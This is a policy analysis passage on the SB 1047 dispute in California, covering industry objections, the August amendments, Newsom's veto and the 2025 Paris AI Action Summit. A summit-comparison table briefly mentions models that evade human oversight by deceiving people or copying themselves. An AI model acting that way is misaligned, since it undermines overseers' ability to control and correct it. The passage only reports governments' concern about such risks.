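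Y Combinator argued in its letter that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burden, which would create "a massive incentive" to take innovation elsewhere. Wiener (2024) called this inaccurate in his 1 July reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the bill, like the state's data privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A company could therefore avoid the bill only by not doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy.

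The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had investments in nearly 100 AI developers. In its answer of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that nothing in the text required a developer to do business in California or have any other connection with the state. The final bill did not contain such a requirement either. California's privacy law, by contrast, expressly covers companies that do business in the state.

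Wiener was probably right that moving out of California would not have freed a company from the bill's safety testing. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that it would, because courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. But the bill regulated the release of models as well as their training, and a Texas company that sells a model to Californians is releasing it in California. A court might have excused that company from the duties that applied before training, but it would have had good reason to enforce the duties that applied before release. Wiener could have removed the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill, but he did not.

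Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states far more than it benefited Californians. That argument is hard to reconcile with the firm's claim that out-of-state developers would be exempt. The firm cited the 2023 Supreme Court case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, but California won that case. The Court let the state ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all of those pigs came from other states.

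Neither side had direct evidence of how the bill would affect talent. Wiener noted that people had predicted an exodus after earlier regulations, including the privacy law, and that San Francisco had recovered after commentators declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology. Those laws did not cover frontier models, so his examples show only that such predictions are often wrong. Andreessen Horowitz answered that in 2023 California ranked ninth among the states in new technology businesses, and that San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs. It also named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters to other states or built major facilities there.

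These figures describe California before SB 1047 and cover the whole technology industry. According to a newspaper headline in the firm's footnotes, Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to Houston to save costs and recruit staff. The example given for Apple was a new campus in North Carolina. These examples are evidence that companies care about costs, but they don't show that a testing duty for models costing over $100 million to train would add enough to those costs to matter.

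In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who thought that "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance" would not make Silicon Valley disappear. Her view is consistent with the reasons AI companies stay near one another, which include access to investors and a large pool of experienced staff, but it depends on the burden being small.

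### Start-ups and universities

In their letters, opponents presented start-ups as the main victims. Wiener replied that start-ups were not covered, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called that threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more. Its evidence was that several start-ups had raised well over $100 million from investors. But a company can spend that much on salaries, failed experiments and serving customers without training any single model that costs over $100 million.

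The firm's argument about fine-tuning was stronger. The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so Wiener's statement that the bill covered only models above $100 million was not strictly true. This made little difference in practice. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $30 million, which few small companies could spend on adapting someone else's model. The $10 million minimum that lawmakers added in August mattered mainly for the future, when computing power would be cheaper.

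Andreessen Horowitz made two further claims about the bill's scope that its text does not support. The firm counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including Llama 3.1, as evidence that the definition was already beginning to cover the industry's models. That threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a covered model, not to train one from scratch, so none of the three would have qualified. The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill placed its safety duties on developers, and a company that modified a covered model became a developer only if its fine-tuning exceeded that threshold.

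More models would have crossed the main threshold over time, as Andreessen Horowitz predicted, because the training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold each year. But the bill would still have exempted models that cost less than a fixed $100 million to train, however many operations they used. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that if a dangerous model one day cost less than that, the bill would miss it until the Legislature acted.

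Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, argued in Fortune in August that the bill would harm universities, small companies and open-source development. Her start-up, World Labs, had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, though that does not make her argument wrong. Dozens of other academics signed a letter saying that the bill would hamper research and interfere with academic freedom, according to *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* in Platformer.

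No university was training models at a cost of $100 million, so the bill would have affected academics only indirectly. They study and adapt models that large companies release, and would have less to work with if those companies stopped. In return, Wiener's bill offered them CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but the provisions on the cluster would have had no effect until the Legislature funded it.

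### The claim about prison

Y Combinator's letter said the bill's penalty for perjury meant that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", a passage quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) was more carefully worded and warned of possible imprisonment for misrepresenting what a model could do.

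That summer's version of the bill would have required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might reasonably cause and how far their safety protocol might fail to prevent them. Y Combinator's description of this clause was false because perjury in California requires a person to state as true something they know to be false. A developer would not have committed perjury by making an honest but mistaken forecast, or because a customer misused a model. Wiener made this point in July.

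Andreessen Horowitz then shifted to a narrower complaint, that officers would have to swear to the likelihood and magnitude of risks with no agreed method for estimating them. A prosecutor might later accuse them of leaving out a risk they knew about, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less useful to the state. This is a sensible criticism of sworn forecasts, but it concerns wasted effort and excessive caution. A conviction for an honest judgement would still have been very unlikely.

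Lawmakers removed the perjury clause in August. The final bill required a signed statement of compliance, and the Attorney General could enforce the bill only through civil actions. By the time the Legislature voted, nothing in the bill's text supported the claim that it would send developers to prison.

### Liability for models that others modify

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop others from downloading the model and training it to ignore its safeguards. Meta was the leading American company to release large models this way. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained in a letter to Wiener about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and a mandate to meet standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

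This objection was more specific and harder to answer than the prediction that companies would leave. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care with both the model and "covered model derivatives". This duty extended to copies outside the developer's control, while the duty to maintain a shutdown capability covered only copies the developer controlled. Responsibility would pass to another company only if that company fine-tuned the model heavily enough to become a developer itself.

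The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the bill but doubted that developers could meet this duty. Under the June text, the original developer had to guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. But much less fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI had said that its models began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that amount. The committee's remedy was to let a state body revise the threshold from 2027, too late to help a company deciding whether to publish a model in 2025.

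Wiener argued that the bill created little new liability, since people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under tort law. He wrote that SB 1047 allowed only the Attorney General to sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The final text was broader than he described, because it allowed penalties for an imminent threat as well as actual harm, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction over any violation.

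Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was narrower than Wiener suggested, because contracts between developers and users often limit claims for economic loss. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to a product, so a developer could not have used an open-source licence to pass this risk to its users. This added burden would have been greater for Meta than for OpenAI, which kept its most capable models on its own servers and could monitor how customers used them.

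The August amendments reduced the burden on developers. The July text had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, whereas the final bill required reasonable care, a standard that courts have long applied in negligence cases. A developer would not have been liable merely because somebody misused its model. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer failed to take sensible precautions, and a court would have compared its protocol with those of other leading developers.

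That comparison would have been awkward for an open developer, because one of the main precautions available to its competitors is not publishing the weights. A court might have decided that publishing a dangerous model was itself careless, or that it was reasonable given the benefits of open research. Wiener said he strongly supported open-source development, and the bill reserved a seat for the open-source community on its oversight board, but he could not say how a court would decide.

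The final text also appears to contain a drafting error in its definition of a derivative, which included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this left out the cheap modifications that most worried Meta. The bill's supporters read it differently. Gandhi explained that responsibility would move to the company doing the fine-tuning once it spent over $10 million, which implies that the original developer remained responsible below that amount. The bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, so they could not safely have relied on the literal wording.

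The complaint about a "kill switch" was easier to resolve. Y Combinator and others feared that developers would have to be able to shut down models that people had already downloaded, which is impossible. Wiener wrote in July that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, but the bill's definition of a full shutdown still didn't make this clear. The clause on derivatives covered only copies under the developer's control, while the clause on covered models had no such limit. Andreessen Horowitz noticed the discrepancy, and the final bill limited both clauses.

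### Lofgren's warning about withheld models

Opposition from Democrats in Congress made it harder for Wiener to dismiss the competitiveness argument as lobbying. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wrote to him on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. She called this "not entirely speculative", citing Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models from Europe.

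Developers could not have avoided the bill by incorporating elsewhere, because it did not depend on where they were registered. Many Californian technology companies already incorporate in Delaware. Withholding a model was the more serious threat, as it is against any rule that covers sales. But when Meta withheld a product in Europe, its complaint was about data protection, not the AI Act. Andreessen Horowitz cited Meta's decision alongside a delay by Apple, which had blamed an EU law on competition in digital markets. These cases show that both companies would withhold a product from a large market over a legal dispute, but not that safety testing would cause them to do so.

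A company would also have found it difficult to exclude California, where many leading developers and many of their business customers had staff. Meta could refuse to license its models to companies based in the EU without giving up its headquarters or home market. The same restriction in California would have excluded neighbouring companies and, in principle, Meta itself.

Lofgren devoted more of her argument to other objections. She wrote that the science of testing models was in its infancy and that the bill would require companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. She also worried about open source. Small companies could use advanced models because large companies had released them, and she expected large companies to stop if they were liable for other people's misuse. A month earlier, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had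 advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet.

Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just issued a detailed draft on testing powerful models, and that waiting for complete standards would mean never passing a law. The final bill only required developers to consider such guidance, not follow it. Lofgren was still right that the field had no settled test for critical harm. This would have raised compliance costs, because a company that doesn't know how much testing is enough will tend to do more.

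Wiener's other main defence was that the largest developers had already promised to do these tests, first to the White House in 2023 and then at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. If they kept those promises, the bill's testing requirements would add little cost. But SB 1047 also required an annual independent audit and a sworn or signed statement to the Attorney General, and it exposed developers to liability for damages, none of which the promises covered. Wiener's argument is much stronger on testing than on legal risk, which open developers feared most.

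On 15 August eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* (2024) reported that they repeated the relocation argument and also criticised the bill for concentrating on extreme risks and neglecting deepfakes and disinformation. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Wiener pointed out that California's legislators normally address separate problems in separate bills, and that they were considering about 30 other AI bills, several of which dealt with deepfakes and discrimination.

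### OpenAI's case for federal rules

On 21 August OpenAI (2024) also opposed SB 1047, in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. He wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead California's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He relied on Lofgren's letter for the claim about companies and gave no evidence for the claim about engineers.

Kwon mainly argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI. He wrote that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have expertise that states lack. If states competed with those agencies for the few available specialists, both would have too few. He also thought that a federal framework, instead of a patchwork of state laws, would help the United States keep its lead over China.

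The point about expertise is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but the United States did not have one. As OpenAI described them, none of the bills it said it supported would have required a developer to test a frontier model before release. One would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models. The others concerned access to research computing and education about AI. OpenAI also relied on Biden's executive order, which President Trump rescinded five months later.

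Wiener responded that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That was only a slight exaggeration, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new oversight board but objected to the state controlling them, not to what they required. SB 1047 also stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Congress could therefore have replaced it at any time, and passing it would not have limited the federal government's options, except perhaps the option of not regulating.

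Opponents seldom explained how a Californian law would help China. Andreessen Horowitz claimed on a website it set up against the bill that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In its letter to Wiener, the firm wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up. A long delay to American releases could matter if that was true, but SB 1047 imposed no waiting period and allowed companies to test a model while preparing it for sale.

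The bill could more plausibly have hurt American competitiveness through its effect on open models. If Meta had stopped publishing its best models for fear of liability, start-ups and researchers around the world might have built on Chinese ones instead. This argument depends entirely on the rule about modified models, and lawmakers could have answered it by changing that rule and keeping the rest of the bill.

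### The August amendments and Anthropic

The bill had changed considerably by the time OpenAI wrote. The Assembly's appropriations committee voted 11 to 3 on 15 August to approve it with amendments, and the new text appeared on 19 August. Lawmakers amended it again on 22 August. The table compares the July text, as Andreessen Horowitz described it, with the final bill.

| Subject | July text | Final bill |
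|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Annual declaration | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, no perjury clause |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | No division; a nine-member board and an existing agency |
| Fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
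| Shutdown | Every covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Court orders | Could include shutting down or deleting a model | Injunctions, with no mention of deletion |
| Confidential documents | No protection from public records requests | Protocols and audit reports exempt |

Several of these changes directly addressed the opponents' complaints. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to the perjury clause, the vague standard, the new division's powers, the definition of a shutdown and the lack of confidentiality. The firm and Y Combinator still opposed the amended bill. No amendment could meet their remaining objection, which was to the basic idea that the state should hold a developer responsible for what its model could do.

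Anthropic, a San Francisco company that competes directly with OpenAI, offered in July to support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for disasters they had caused, instead of enforcing detailed rules before any harm occurred, and it wanted lawmakers to remove the proposed division from the bill. Lawmakers accepted some of these requests. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was substantially better and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, although he was not certain of this. He thought companies like his could manage the burden of complying.

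Anthropic and OpenAI reached opposite conclusions on the same day, though they were based in the same city, sold similar products and would have had the same duties under the bill. Anthropic already had a published policy of testing its models for catastrophic risks, so complying would have added less to its costs than to those of a company without such a policy. It may also have hoped that the bill would make less careful competitors bear similar costs. Either way, its position undermines the claim that every frontier developer saw SB 1047 as a threat to its business. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training very large models, endorsed the bill a few days later.

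### The votes

The California State Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to its *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to FastDemocracy. Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office instead give the votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

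Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, even though the August bill was milder. In the Assembly, 15 members did not vote. The 48 votes in favour were enough to pass the bill but six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom had until the end of September to decide on SB 1047. On 17 September, before announcing a decision, he discussed the bill at a San Francisco conference held by the software company Salesforce. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said of California's position in AI. He worried that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers, and he distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. Opponents of the bill had made the same arguments.

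Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September for a different stated reason. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

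Competitiveness was a minor part of Newsom's veto message. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned that the bill might curtail beneficial innovation, but he did not predict that any company or engineer would leave. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California might well need its own rules if Congress failed to act. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated her view that AI safety was a federal matter (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

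Newsom's objection to the bill's focus on large models also conflicts with what most opponents wanted. Start-ups and investors had complained that SB 1047 might cover too many companies, and regulating small models that could be dangerous would cover even more. The $100 million threshold that Newsom criticised was the bill's main protection for small developers.

Newsom's remarks on 17 September show that he was thinking about California's lead less than two weeks before the veto, so the competitiveness argument likely influenced him. He may have been convinced by the objection that the bill regulated models by size, or he may have preferred to justify a veto on safety grounds because the bill was popular and its opponents were wealthy companies. Pressure from Pelosi and other Democrats could have mattered as much as either. The public record doesn't establish how much each motive mattered,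 and his veto message contains no finding that the bill would have driven business away.

Governor Newsom's later decisions make it less likely that he found a size threshold unacceptable in itself. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models after the veto. In 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which again used 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

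## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit could produce at most a statement with no legal force. It still mattered to the competitiveness argument because a country that regulates frontier models loses less if its rivals do the same, and these summits were the main place where governments discussed whether they would regulate. Senator Wiener had also used the promises companies made at the previous summit, in Seoul, as one of his main defences of SB 1047.

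### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris compared

The governments' texts show how the subject changed from one summit to the next. The UK government published the Bletchley Declaration from the first summit, held in November 2023. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects three texts from the second summit, and the ministers' statement is the most detailed. The third, the AI Action Summit, ended with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

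| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Possible catastrophic harm, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves | No mention; under safety, a promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" |
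| Testing | Developers of unusually powerful systems have a strong responsibility to test them | Governments will promote credible outside evaluations and help identify thresholds for severe risk | No new commitment; a note of the earlier voluntary ones |
| Growth and access | Inclusive growth, and help for developing countries to build AI capacity | Innovation and inclusivity, as goals related to safety | The main subject: digital divides, jobs, energy use and public-interest AI |

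Growth and access were therefore in the declarations from the beginning. The Paris statement differed mainly in leaving out severe risk, along with the unfinished work of defining it. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU had agreed to define when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement of its kind, and ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no explanation of what happened to them.

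Companies did better at meeting the same deadline. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised in Seoul to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. According to the British government's announcement, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they set. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks or drafts in the days before the Paris summit. Zhipu and Mistral, another signatory, had not published one when the summit opened.

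More governments signed the weaker Paris text. France's first list of signatories named 57 states, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia. China signed at Bletchley and in Paris, but did not join the Seoul ministers' statement or the testing agreement in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries, the EU and ten companies or laboratories, including Mistral, joined the testing agreement. Perhaps no text about weapons and loss of control could have won as many signatures as the Paris text, but the organisers did not present the omission of these subjects as a compromise.

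The Paris statement also contains no call for deregulation. Its signatories wanted to create conditions for innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration. They launched a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. The statement focuses mainly on inequality and energy, and the competitiveness argument came from the summit's speeches and investment announcements.

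Those speeches did not shape the text either. Severe risk had dropped out of the summit's statement before Vance arrived in Paris. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all member states had approved the EU's endorsement by the evening of 6 February. The next day, the Council circulated the version for adoption, with only a small change to its title.

### What had changed since January

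In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and, three days later, signed his own, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. It directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. Trump's supporters treated the repeal as removing a handicap. In Europe, the argument became that the EU's rules, though unchanged, were now more burdensome relative to American ones. Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit* reported that the repeal had increased pressure on the EU to regulate more lightly and keep its companies competitive.

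The other event was the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January, the day Trump took office. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and anyone could download it for free. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day because investors doubted how many of its chips developers would need. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model, V3, at about $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, but many people repeated it as the cost of catching up with America.

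David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, quickly used DeepSeek to argue against safety rules. He wrote that R1 proved Trump right to rescind Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. This is a clear example of the claim that foreign rivals will overtake American companies. It fits the facts poorly, because Biden's reporting duties did not stop anyone from releasing a model. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, while those duties were in force, and Sacks did not name a product that they had delayed.

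DeepSeek was better evidence against compute thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. V3 would escape the extra duties unless the Commission designated it, while a European developer that crossed the threshold to reach the same ability would have them automatically.

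Others drew different conclusions from the same model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's progress made controls on advanced chip exports to China more important. Such controls can protect a lead without changing domestic safety rules. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the Guardian that a closer race was usually bad for safety, since a company that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. In his view, DeepSeek made common rules more necessary but harder to get.

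European law also applied to Chinese companies. On 30 January, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told the authority that European law did not apply. The order was about privacy and could not remove copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

### Vance's objections

In *Remarks*, his first major speech abroad as vice president, Vance (2025) told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about opportunity and was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety". He promised that the United States would remain the leader in AI and that the most powerful systems would run on chips designed and made there. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance attends AI Action Summit* connects his position with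 Trump's order of 23 January, and Vance referred to the action plan that the order required.

In his summit speech, US Vice President JD Vance criticized two European laws by name. He objected on free speech grounds to the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, citing its rules on taking down content and on "so-called misinformation". His complaint about the GDPR was closer to a competitiveness argument. He said small firms faced endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked users in the EU. He did not mention the AI Act, or any law that required a developer to test a model.

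Vance also objected to safety regulation more generally, saying that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He said incumbent companies were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation, and argued that a government should therefore ask whether a safety rule served the public or the incumbent that had requested it.

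That suspicion has less force against a rule that exempts small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta, all established companies, had argued against SB 1047.

Vance also credited America's "open regulatory environment" for its investment in AI. He expected the world to spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028 and said that over half would probably go to the United States. But he had already listed other American advantages, including semiconductor design and advanced algorithms, and he gave no reason to think that regulation explained more of the investment gap than those did, or than the shortage of European capital that Draghi had described.

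Vance did not mention DeepSeek. The German broadcaster DW linked the company to his warning that partnering with authoritarian governments means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". His examples in that passage were security cameras and 5G equipment, which such governments had subsidised and exported. Many in the audience were probably thinking of DeepSeek, but Vance was telling them which supplier to choose, not arguing that safety rules had let China catch up.

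Near the end of the speech, Vance added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". The R Street Institute welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution, which accurately describes the priorities Vance set out. But the speech made a thin case against safety testing, because Vance never said what testing would cost or whom it would delay.

### Macron and von der Leyen

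President Macron had spoken the evening before, mostly about money and speed. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in France from French and foreign companies, much of it for data centres. He said this was on the same scale as recent American announcements, given the relative size of the two countries. He seems to have had in mind Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in January. The comparison is fair by population, since the United States has about five times as many people as France, but both figures were pledges.

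Macron argued for simpler rules because Europe had talent and money but was "most of the time too slow" and had to synchronise with the rest of the world. He proposed to follow the example of Notre-Dame cathedral, which France had rebuilt in five years after a fire by fixing a date, streamlining procedures and putting one person in charge. He wanted to do the same for data centres and for authorisations to bring products to market.

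Those complaints are mostly about permits. A developer needs permission to build a data centre and connect it to the grid, but the AI Act does not require approval before the release of a general-purpose model. Macron also promised to keep protecting copyright and children. The next day, shortly after Vance spoke, Macron said that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", according to the Oman Observer's *AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron*. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* treated the summit as France's shift away from strict regulation, but the French government had already favoured lighter rules in 2023, when it tried to keep binding duties for general-purpose models out of the AI Act.

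Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people "instead of 27 different national regulations" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). The Act's opponents often use the same argument against fragmented rules, as American companies do when they complain about a patchwork of state laws. Her defence assumes that all 27 national governments would otherwise have passed their own laws, which nobody can check, and some might have passed none. It is still a good answer to anyone who wants one market without common rules, because a company that dislikes dealing with 27 regulators gains from an EU-wide law even if it would prefer a lighter one.

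She added that safety was in the interest of business because AI needed people's confidence. She then promised to cut red tape but did not say which requirements she would remove. She also rejected the idea that Europe had already lost, saying that leadership was "still up for grabs" and that most industries had barely begun to adopt AI.

A group of companies and investors had pledged €150 billion to invest in AI, and von der Leyen announced a further €50 billion through a new programme called InvestAI. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), €20 billion of the €200 billion total was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. The EU was also putting €10 billion into 12 smaller centres, where start-ups could use public supercomputers.

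These promises came six months after the AI Act entered into force, so the law had evidently not stopped investment in European AI. But most of the money was for computing infrastructure, and the Act's duties fall on those who develop and use AI. A fund that finances a data centre has little reason to care about model evaluations. The sums are therefore much weaker evidence about whether investors would back a European rival to OpenAI.

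### Two refusals to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement, for largely different reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but felt that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave almost the same explanation in a July letter to another member of the House of Lords. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

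According to that explanation, the British wanted more on security, not less regulation. A footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, which may be one reason it did not address security. But terrorists can misuse a civilian model, and ministers at the Seoul summit had been able to discuss that risk. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with in the statement. Many suspected that the government wanted to please Trump, which Downing Street denied. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes another government explanation, that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". The word "opportunity" would also have pleased Washington.

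According to PYMNTS, a British official also told reporters that the government had objected to wording it could not change. Britain had started the summits, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued that refusing to sign undermined the country's credibility.

The American government gave no official reason for not signing the summit statement, as the Law Gazette noted. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a similar Politico report about the words "sustainable" and "inclusive". This is plausible, since Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement on his first day in office. The refusal to sign was the best-known act of American defiance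 at the summit, but it was probably not about safety rules, since the statement contained hardly any.

### Had the summit dropped safety?

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement on 11 February. He expected AI systems to resemble a new country full of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, and he thought governments were moving too slowly. He wanted them to enforce openness about the safety plans companies had promised at Seoul, and to help outsiders test models for dangerous abilities. He accepted Vance's premise about the race, since he also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, but he rejected Vance's conclusion about safety. As with SB 1047, the openness rule he wanted would have been a small burden for Anthropic.

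The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab made a similar criticism in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The criticism accurately describes the speeches, but competition does little to explain why the summit's statement moved from safety towards access and sustainability.

The organisers answered that the earlier summits had been too narrow. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* lists trust in AI as one of five themes, alongside public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. More than 800 participants had prepared these themes in groups that met from the summer of 2024, well before Trump's election. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, later said that fears about AI used to be "broad and almost science fiction-like" and had become more focused, according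 to Science|Business. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, went further and praised Vance for no longer treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Bouverot and her colleagues had a point about jobs and energy, which affect far more people today than a hypothetical weapon does. But they could have added those subjects without dropping safety. The Seoul ministers had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in one document and were quite specific about all three. The fears that Bouverot found too broad had become narrower partly because governments had paid scientists to study them.

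Governments had commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio led about 100 experts, including nominees from 30 countries, and they published the full report on 29 January 2025, in time for Paris. It reviewed evidence on misuse, malfunctions and wider effects such as job losses, but did not recommend particular policies. It warned that companies and governments under competitive pressure may give less priority to managing risks, which is the problem at the centre of the competitiveness argument. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove unnecessary but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

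In Seoul, leaders had said that they would use such assessments to guide and align their policies. The report gave national officials a common source on what models could do, but it did not become the basis for an agreement. Researchers presented it in Paris, where the signatories of the summit's statement did not mention it and instead repeated their support for a separate scientific panel at the United Nations.

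### The withdrawn liability law

On the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted its 2025 work programme, in which it said it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The commissioners and their staff had to prepare the programme beforehand, so the withdrawal is very unlikely to have been a concession to Vance, although many people saw it as one.

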